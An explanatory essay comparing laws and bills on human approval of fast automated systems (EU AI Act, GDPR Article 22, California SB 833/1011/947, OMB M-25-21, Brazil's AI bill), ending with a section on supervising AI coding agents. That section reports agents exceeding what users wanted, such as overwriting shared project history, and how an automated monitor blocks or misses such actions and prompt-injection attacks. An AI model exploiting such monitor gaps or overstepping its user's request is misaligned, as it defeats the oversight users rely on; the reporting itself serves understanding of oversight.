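Article 14, as published on the European Commission's website with amendments up to 27 July 2026, has no exception for systems that act faster than people can react. An exception is hardly necessary, because the article requires approval before action only for biometric matches. The provider of a fast system can comply with built-in limits, alarms and a stop function. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "in-built operational constraints" that the system cannot override.

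The Commission's 2021 proposal said that overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted to add that the system must come to a halt in a safe state, "except if the human interference increases the risks" or would impair performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the safe-state requirement but omits the exception.

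The surviving requirement that a system halt in a safe state addresses much of the danger that Parliament's deleted exception was meant to address. If an insulin pump stopped delivering insulin when a nurse pressed the stop button, the patient could be in danger within hours, so the pump would not have halted in a safe state. The provider has to design a safer response to the button, such as switching to a fixed low dose and sounding an alarm. Under Parliament's exception, the provider might have argued that stopping was dangerous and left out the button.

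The words about performance would have created a bigger loophole. A weak overseer can add more errors than they remove, so a provider could have cited average performance to justify removing the stop function. That function is meant for serious failures, when the averages no longer apply.

Parliament's concern about risk was still reasonable. A surgical robot closing an artery may be unable to stop safely for a few seconds. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow its provider to delay the halt until the artery is closed, but the provider would have to rely on that interpretation because there is no explicit rule.

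Article 14 does not directly govern many of the fastest systems. Annex III does not list share trading. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a Patriot battery would be outside the Act. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the EU intends to add corresponding requirements to them. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add the requirements to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. How strictly a fast machine needs a human overseer will therefore depend largely on rules that specialists in each industry help to write.

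### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and complying without them would have cost companies much more. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

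If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not significantly changed. Most AI products change often, which should limit how many systems stay exempt, but the rule gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

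The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

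A technical standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to supply the details of human oversight, and also covers logging and transparency. European standards bodies were still developing it in December 2025, according to AESIA. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, providers who follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standard could therefore settle practical questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as how to show that an overseer can intervene in time.

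### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's other line is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It covers solely automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article does not depend on a list of uses or on whether the software is AI. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application normally qualifies, but recommending a film does not.

Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions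 apply to sensitive data, such as health or religion.

These exceptions depend on need, legal authority and consent, so speed alone does not qualify. A high volume of cases, however, can help establish need. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones, because it could not practically find suitable candidates otherwise.

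### The SCHUFA judgment

Companies could once easily avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. One company could calculate a score, another could make the formal decision, and each could say the rule did not apply to it. The Court of Justice closed most of this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision,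 the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not have the details and SCHUFA would not have to disclose them.

The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, while one that rejects 60 after looking at their income and savings probably does not. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell, because low-scoring applicants may also have low incomes, and a careful lender could reject most of them for that reason. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 should therefore record what else its staff considered.

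In February 2025 the Court added a duty to explain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

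According to the authorities' 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An official who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result does not count as a reviewer.

Courts have checked companies' descriptions of their own procedures. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

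Article 22 is stricter than the AI Act in requiring genuine judgement in each case, since supervision of the system as a whole may satisfy Article 14 of the Act. But it is more lenient once a person has genuinely made the decision. Article 22 then no longer applies, even if that person is bad at spotting the system's mistakes, whereas the AI Act would still require the provider and deployer to make oversight effective.

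### The proposed amendment and the British reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill from the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article would set out when companies may make solely automated decisions, rather than state a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain. The most important change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender with 50 loan applications a day, which a few employees could easily handle, would then have a much better case for automating all the decisions.

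Britain has gone further in relaxing the rules. It inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful.

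Under the reform, a human reviews a decision only after it is made, and only for people who ask. Suppose an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to consider each rejection, reviewing them all takes 150 hours. If only 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, it takes seven and a half hours. The other 855 get no review, and they will include people who were wrongly rejected and had no reason to suspect it. An employer could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of them.

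An EU employer who relies on the contract exception must offer much the same remedies as a British one, but only the EU employer must first show that automation is necessary.

### Four systems under both laws

| System | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| CV screener that ranks applicants | High-risk | Applies to applicants whom nobody meaningfully considers |
| Ordinary spam filter | Not high-risk | Normally does not apply, because the effects are minor |
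| The bank's fraud filter | Not high-risk | Probably does not apply to one refused dinner payment, but may apply to a frozen account |
| Grid controller that cuts off districts to prevent a wider blackout | High-risk if it is a safety component at a critical operator | Normally does not apply, because it makes no decision about a person |

The CV screener is on the Annex III list, and none of the exceptions applies because ranking applicants by suitability is profiling. Suppose it ranks 1,000 people and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. This may satisfy Article 14 if the recruiter is trained, monitors the rankings for bias, and can override them and switch the screener off. But nobody has considered the other 950 applicants, so their rejections are solely automated under Article 22, and the employer needs an exception. If a recruiter instead reads all 1,000 applications with an open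 mind, Article 22 no longer applies, but the screener is still high-risk. A simpler tool that only files applications by the post applied for would probably be neither high-risk nor covered by Article 22.

Annex III does not list the spam filter. Its provider and business users must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a general duty that the Digital Omnibus softened, but they need not appoint an overseer. An employer that repurposes the filter to discard job applications, however, must appoint one. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties, so the employer would have to meet design requirements that the filter's original maker never considered.

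The grid controller's classification depends on whether it is a "safety component". The European Commission's draft also limits this category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. A controller that cuts off one district to save the rest of the grid clearly has a safety function. It may have to act within a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator to approve each cut, and Article 14 does not require such approval. The provider must still offer a way to halt the controller safely, perhaps by handing over to conventional relays that follow fixed rules.

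Software that only advises the control room is harder to classify. The draft excludes electricity demand forecasts from the high-risk class, along with a system that warns of outages as one precaution among several. Under the draft, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. In practice, the same alert could do both. Exempting software because an operator checks its alerts is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own principle that adding a person does not change a system's classification. Until the Commission clarifies this, a cautious provider would assume that its software is high-risk if a failure could cause operators to miss a dangerous fault.

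## Laws and bills that excuse human approval when it is impracticable

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't need an exception for fast systems because it seldom requires approval before action. A law that requires a person to approve every action needs one, or it will ban machines that are useful only because they act immediately. Two infrastructure bills by California state senator Jerry McNerney had this problem. SB 833 ended up with a very loose exception, and SB 1011 initially had none. A third bill, SB 947, became law without an exception for speed, which it didn't need because it covers decisions that can wait.

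### SB 833: approval unless it is "substantially disruptive"

SB 833, a 2025 bill, covered state agencies that use AI or other automated decision systems to run critical infrastructure such as dams, transport and emergency services. From July 2026, it would have required each agency to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out.

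In July 2025 McNerney agreed to soften the requirement for prior human approval, in an amendment printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation" of the system, the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically for accuracy and reliability. Systems exempt from prior approval would still have required real-time monitoring.

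Some exception to human approval was necessary. California's transport department, for example, has tried AI-controlled traffic signals. If such a system adjusted 100 junctions every two minutes, it would make 3,000 adjustments an hour. At ten seconds per approval, the department would need more than eight people on duty around the clock, and they would probably have nothing useful to add. The department would learn much more from a weekly review of queues and collisions.

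But the wording would also have excused systems whose decisions could wait for approval. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide when to open the spillway gates of a dam. A wrong release could flood a town, and engineers usually have hours to review the decision. If the dam has no night shift, however, requiring approval would delay overnight gate movements until morning, and the staff could truthfully call that "substantially disruptive". Almost any approval step disrupts a system designed to run by itself, so the exemption should have depended on how much harm the delay would do, not on how much approval would disrupt the system.

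The agency's own employees would have applied this test. An agency had to appoint only one, who would also write the annual assessment of its compliance with the law. The bill did not define "substantially disruptive" or require measurements, written reasons or anyone else's consent. California's technology department would have received a summary of each assessment, but it could not have overruled the agency under the bill, and the public could not have demanded a copy. State bodies had just told the same department that they used no high-risk systems, so there was reason to doubt that they would judge their own exceptions well. The bill also did not define "periodically", so an agency could have reviewed its dam only once a year.

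McNerney also removed the bill's incident reporting system, partly because it might have conflicted with other bills. Industry groups led by TechNet had objected that the reports could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the reports, but without any reports the state would have found it harder to learn that an exempt system had failed. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Periodic review is a form of trial and error because it finds mistakes only after the system has made them.

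The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in June 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records that the bill stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee at the end of August.

### Reclosers and gas shut-off valves

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, according to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The new bill covered electricity and gas utilities instead of state agencies. As introduced, it barred a utility from using a high-risk automated decision system unless a person reviewed and approved the system's output. Engineering decisions required a licensed engineer, and high-risk systems could not carry out actions or update records on their own. The bill also required utilities to test automated systems for 18 months, with people approving every change, before using them in live operations.

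The bill's definition of "high-risk" included systems that isolate faults, switch circuits or adjust the flow of gas. According to *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis for the bill's first hearing, this would have covered automatic reclosers and gas shut-off valves that utilities have long relied on. Requiring human approval for every output might have prevented utilities from using them.

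A recloser is a switch on a power line that opens automatically, within a fraction of a second, when it detects a fault, such as the surge of current when a branch touches the wires. It then waits briefly and closes again. If the branch has fallen clear, the power stays on and customers notice only a flicker. If the fault remains, the recloser opens again, and after a few attempts it stays open until a crew fixes the problem.

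Requiring a dispatcher to approve the power cut would fail the time-window test. Suppose the dispatcher takes 30 seconds to approve it, while the recloser alone would take a tenth of a second. A broken wire could then throw sparks onto dry grass for 300 times as long. If a storm triggered 200 reclosers within ten minutes, one dispatcher would need 100 minutes to respond to them all.

Unlike cutting the power, turning it back on can start a fire if the wire is lying on the ground, and it can usually wait. Suppose a utility has 800 temporary faults a year, each of which cuts off 500 customers, and a crew needs two hours to inspect a line. If a crew had to inspect the line every time, customers would lose a total of 800,000 hours of electricity a year. If only 20 of the faults happen on days of extreme fire danger, inspecting the line after just those would reduce the loss to 20,000 hours. California's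 utilities already switch off automatic reclosing in risky areas during the fire season. A good rule would therefore let the recloser cut the power by itself but require a person to approve turning it back on when the fire danger is high, whereas SB 1011 treated both actions alike.

An automatic shut-off valve closes a gas pipeline when a pressure change suggests a rupture or a seismic sensor detects an earthquake. Waiting for people to close the valve can be dangerous. In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. The line had no automatic or remotely controlled valves, and the utility took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

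Still, the case for removing the human is weaker here than for the recloser. An operator with a remotely controlled valve could stop the gas within minutes of a single rupture, and might recognise when pressure has dropped only because customers turned up their heating on a cold morning. If a mistaken closure cuts off 10,000 homes and a technician needs 20 minutes to restart the gas safely in each, the utility faces more than 3,300 hours of work. The case is stronger in an earthquake, because dozens of pipes may break at once and the operators may have to evacuate.

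### The unions' case and the utilities' case

The unions that sponsored SB 1011 were mostly worried about other kinds of system. In the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions said that utilities were using AI to shorten document searches that take hours. It feared that they would extend AI to core operational decisions without proper rules, and that they would replace experienced engineers and field workers. It argued that even small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to a gas leak or wildfire that nobody detects in time.

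The two fears are connected, since a utility that lets its experienced engineers go may have nobody left who can tell when the software is wrong. The argument about maps is strong. Suppose AI software proposes 400 corrections a day to a gas company's map of its pipes, and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 33 hours a day, the work of four or five engineers. But a crew that trusts a wrong map may dig into a gas main, and a correction can almost always wait until the next day.

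The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, replied that the bill would amount to "a de-facto ban" on their automated decision systems. It noted that McNerney had exempted spam filters and firewalls but not reclosers or the platforms that run the grid. The energy committee added that the bill did not say whether its restrictions applied to equipment already in service. If they did, utilities might have had to put working safety devices through the 18-month trial, and complying could have caused some to violate their existing wildfire plans.

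Each side was right about the systems it had in mind. The bill classed both maps and reclosers as high-risk because an error in either can be dangerous, but people have time to approve only the maps.

### How SB 1011 passed the question to the utilities commission

The energy committee suggested that the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates privately owned utilities, write the rules, rather than proposing an exception for fast equipment. Under the revised bill, the commission would have had until 1 January 2028 to adopt standards for the use of AI, including requirements for human review. The commission could also have prohibited a model that made service less safe, reliable or affordable. Publicly owned utilities would have had to adopt policies consistent with the commission's standards.

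The revision also replaced "automated decision system" with "artificial intelligence model", meaning a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An ordinary recloser, which follows fixed thresholds, would probably fall outside that definition, but the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would still cover decades of standard utility technology. Even if the definition excluded older equipment, it would cover a recloser that used AI to distinguish a branch from a broken wire, which a utility might one day install. That recloser would have to act as quickly as its predecessor, so the exemption should depend on the time available and the harm at stake, regardless of the technology.

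In April the bill still contained four conditions for meaningful review. Reviewers had to:

- have relevant expertise in the area of operations that the AI affected
- receive enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output
- be free to reject, change or postpone its use without suffering for it
- work without procedures, performance targets or pressure that made rejection impractical

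These conditions were more specific than the AI Act's, which do not mention time. Suppose a gas company gives an engineer 240 map corrections to check in an eight-hour shift and rewards her for finishing them. She has two minutes for each, and every rejection slows her down. A regulator could have cited the second condition against the time limit and the fourth against the reward, which discourages rejections. The list's main gap was that it described good working conditions but did not require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors.

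GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that amendments of 18 May deleted all four conditions and a list of AI systems that needed rules on approval, including any that could foreseeably cause a power cut or physical harm. The commission would instead set requirements for uses that were "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". Utilities would have to maintain whatever staffing the commission considered sufficient for "meaningful" review, but would no longer have to prove that they had enough reviewers.

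Deleting the list made sense if lawmakers wanted to protect fast equipment, because cutting the power is what a recloser does. The four conditions posed no such danger, because they described how people should conduct a review and would have let the commission decide where reviews took place. Without them, the commission would have had to define "meaningful" itself while utilities and unions argued over the wording.

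Leaving the question to a regulator lets the commission treat valves and maps differently and change its standards without a new law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) suggests that the commission might have to assess uses case by case so that review does not impede safety equipment. The expected cost was in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which customers would have paid through their bills. Opponents doubted that the commission had the expertise. The Southern California Public Power Authority complained that public utilities would need a policy even if they used no AI, which it called a "paper exercise".

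According to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, before the full Senate voted on it.

### SB 947: a dismissal can wait

Governor Gavin Newsom signed McNerney's third bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It applies to public and private employers in California from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to dismiss or discipline a worker, but it may rely primarily on one if a person corroborates the decision. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) makes the law sound stricter, describing it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

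The person must corroborate the decision by checking it against the data behind the system's output or against other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer could still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

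The weak point is that the reviewer may use the system's own data. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver because his van's tracker shows long stops every afternoon. A supervisor sees the stops in the tracker's records and confirms the recommendation. If she had asked the driver, she would have learned that the company's own warehouse kept him waiting at the gate. The first version of the bill would have prevented some of this. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says that this version required "independent verification", a phrase that does not appear in the final law.

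The word "corroborate" can also lead the reviewer to look for evidence that supports the software's recommendation. Most personnel files contain something unflattering, and people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation. The law does not require the employer to hear from the worker before deciding. Workers get a written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and name a contact person. Workers can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The driver could point to the warehouse gate at that stage, after he had lost his job.

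The law makes no exception for employers whose software works quickly or produces too many cases to check. This is reasonable, since a company loses little by keeping a worker for another day or two, while the worker may lose months of income to a mistake. Speed matters only when a worker appears to be stealing data or sabotaging equipment. The law's definition of an automated decision system excludes "identity and access management tools", so an employer could probably still let software lock a suspicious account at once and have a person decide later whether to dismiss the worker.

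A large number of cases is also a poor excuse for skipping human approval. Suppose software recommends 2,000 dismissals a year at a very large company, and a supervisor paid $40 an hour needs three hours to check each one. The checks would cost $240,000, or $120 per dismissal, which is small compared with what a wrongly dismissed worker would lose. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

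The penalty looks low at 500 dollars per violation. An employer that saves 120 dollars by skipping a check saves money on average if the chance of a fine is below 24%. The authorities can seek other remedies, including punitive damages, which may deter employers more. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), workers cannot sue under the law, and the labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it.

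They need only show that the employer used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A company that keeps no record of what the supervisor looked at will have trouble proving either. SB 833, by contrast, let an agency excuse itself without proving anything.

A union can agree to waive the law, but only in a contract that expressly covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from management by algorithm. This exemption is easier to defend than one the employer grants itself, because the workers who would lose the protection help decide what replaces it.

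### M-25-21: what "practicable" applies to

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House's budget office. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it replaced the Biden administration's guidance, M-24-10. The strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. Adding human oversight does not take a system out of this category. Intelligence agencies and small, temporary pilot projects are exempt from these rules.

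For high-impact AI, agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. The next sentence requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". This qualification applies only to the fail-safe, so it does not excuse agencies from human oversight when oversight is impracticable.

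A footnote gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable. The agency must still determine what oversight and accountability are appropriate. For instance, if an AI system in a federal archive detects a fire and releases a gas to put it out, nobody has to approve the release, but the agency has to decide who tests the system, who investigates false alarms and who can take it out of service.

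This rule treats speed more clearly than any of the others, because it excuses only the approval and leaves the rest of the duty in force. The sentence about fail-safes is less satisfactory, because an agency that has always run its equipment without a fail-safe could argue that adding one would be inconsistent with its existing practices. A fast system needs a fail-safe more than a slow one does, since people can rarely correct it in time.

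An agency can also waive a requirement altogether if its chief AI officer finds in writing, after assessing the risks of the particular system in its context, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days with the justification and evidence, and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary.

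The first ground for a waiver compares the harm of complying with the harm of not complying, as any such test should. The second is closer to SB 833's "substantially disruptive", and an understaffed agency could easily abuse it. The memorandum also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the use of AI, which is awkward to combine with refusing waivers. But the officer has good reason to be careful, because granting a waiver means signing a finding, sending the evidence to the White House and repeating the process every year, steps that SB 833 did not require of agency staff.

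### Brazil's exception for impossible or disproportionate supervision

Brazil's AI bill would apply to private companies as well as public bodies. The 2023 text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), lists "effective human supervision" among its principles. The bill's legislative record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the Senate approved a revised text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

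The Senate's text appears to excuse the operator of a high-risk system from human supervision that is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the operator adopts effective alternative measures. If the clause keeps that form, an operator could prove impossibility by showing how quickly the system must act, but whether an effort is disproportionate will depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a lender that makes a profit of 600,000 reais a year would have to spend 500,000 a year on supervision, which would prevent wrongful refusals that cost applicants 2 million. The expense is large compared with the profit but small compared with the harm. The law should specify that effort is to be compared with the harm supervision would prevent, because otherwise unprofitable companies will have a better claim to an exemption than profitable ones.

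The clause is also broader than the footnote in M-25-21, because it covers all supervision and the footnote excuses only approval. Supervision in this wide sense is almost never impossible, because it includes built-in limits, later review and a stop function. A court could read the duty to adopt alternative measures as requiring these safeguards, but the law would be safer if it listed them. In a student thesis on the bill, Bravo (2025) also finds significant gaps in how human supervision would work in practice.

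The Chamber of Deputies may still rewrite the clause. In June 2026 its president postponed the vote because the text was not finished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, was still promoting it in late August during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

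### What takes the place of approval

| Rule | What excuses the operator | Who decides | What it must do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833, as amended in July 2025 | Approval would substantially disrupt the system | The agency's own oversight staff | Review actions periodically and keep monitoring live |
| SB 1011, as introduced | Nothing, if the system is high-risk | Nobody | Does not arise |
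| SB 1011, May 2026 version | Whatever the commission's standards allow | The utilities commission | Follow the standards, due by 2028 |
| SB 947 | A union contract that waives the law | The union and the employer | Protect workers from management by algorithm |
| M-25-21, footnote on safety mechanisms | The mechanism must act at once to prevent harm | The agency | Set up other oversight and accountability |
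| M-25-21, waiver | Compliance would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer | Give written reasons, certify them yearly and normally publish a summary |
| Brazil's bill, Senate text | Supervision is impossible or disproportionate | Probably the operator, at first | Adopt effective alternative measures |

Someone drafting a new rule could combine the better parts of these laws and bills. The exception should apply to particular actions, so that a recloser may cut the power without approval but sometimes need approval to restore it. The operator should have to show in writing that waiting for a person's approval would do more harm than the approval would prevent, and someone outside the operator's organization should be able to reject that finding. In place of approval, the operator should set limits in advance, monitor the system live where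 that helps, and report failures. The finding should expire after a year or whenever the system's use changes.

Under such a rule, the agency with the dam would have to compare the danger of delaying a release to wake an engineer, which might take 20 minutes, with the danger of a wrong release that nobody had checked. On an ordinary night, the delay would not justify skipping approval, and the agency would have to put an engineer on call. During a flash flood it might, and the system could then open the gates by itself, up to a limit that engineers had set in advance.

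## AI agents that take many fast actions

An exception for particular actions is especially useful for AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Opening a dam's spillway gates is a single decision, but an agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database may take hundreds of harmless actions in an hour and then delete the old database. A reviewer who had to approve every action would wear out, but without any approval the agent alone would decide whether to delete the database.

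### Permission prompts

Anthropic has published detailed data on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings in March 2026 required users to approve every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The agent shows the user what it wants to do and waits for approval before acting. Users can also tell the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, or turn the prompts off.

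Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they review a proposal more carefully when it contains something they could disagree with.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. Still, the decline is what one would expect if approving harmless commands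 became a habit and testers read later ones less carefully.

Many users also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A rule that requires a prompt for every action may therefore protect people less than one that requires only a few prompts, unless it also prevents users from turning prompts off.

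### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. New users let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

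Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to monitoring the agent live and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these interruptions concerned the quality of the work rather than its danger.

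Interrupting an agent also doesn't work when an action is irreversible and finishes before the user can step in. A user can stop an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but can't recall an email the agent has already sent to every customer.

Irreversible actions by AI agents seem to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

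Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, but the experiment with the testers supports this conclusion. Neither finding justifies dropping approval for the 0.8%.

### Automated review that escalates to a person

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most of the prompts that ask users to approve actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands and web requests. It makes a quick judgement that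 leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. It receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If the agent cannot ask anyone, it shuts down instead.

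In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the check allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

The check did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

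Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval prompts do not make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 such attacks on its newer models in auto mode failed. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, and real attackers will adapt to the new ones. Anthropic still advises users to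 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An hour's work with five irreversible actions

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an hour to move a small company's customer records to a new system. In 295 of them, it reads files, edits copies and runs tests. In the other five, which are irreversible, it e-mails all the customers, pays two invoices, cancels the contract for the old system and deletes the old database.

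| What the reviewer approves | Time for each action | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 actions | 20 seconds | 100 minutes |
| All 300 actions | 3 minutes | 15 hours |
| The five irreversible actions | 20 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| The five irreversible actions | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |

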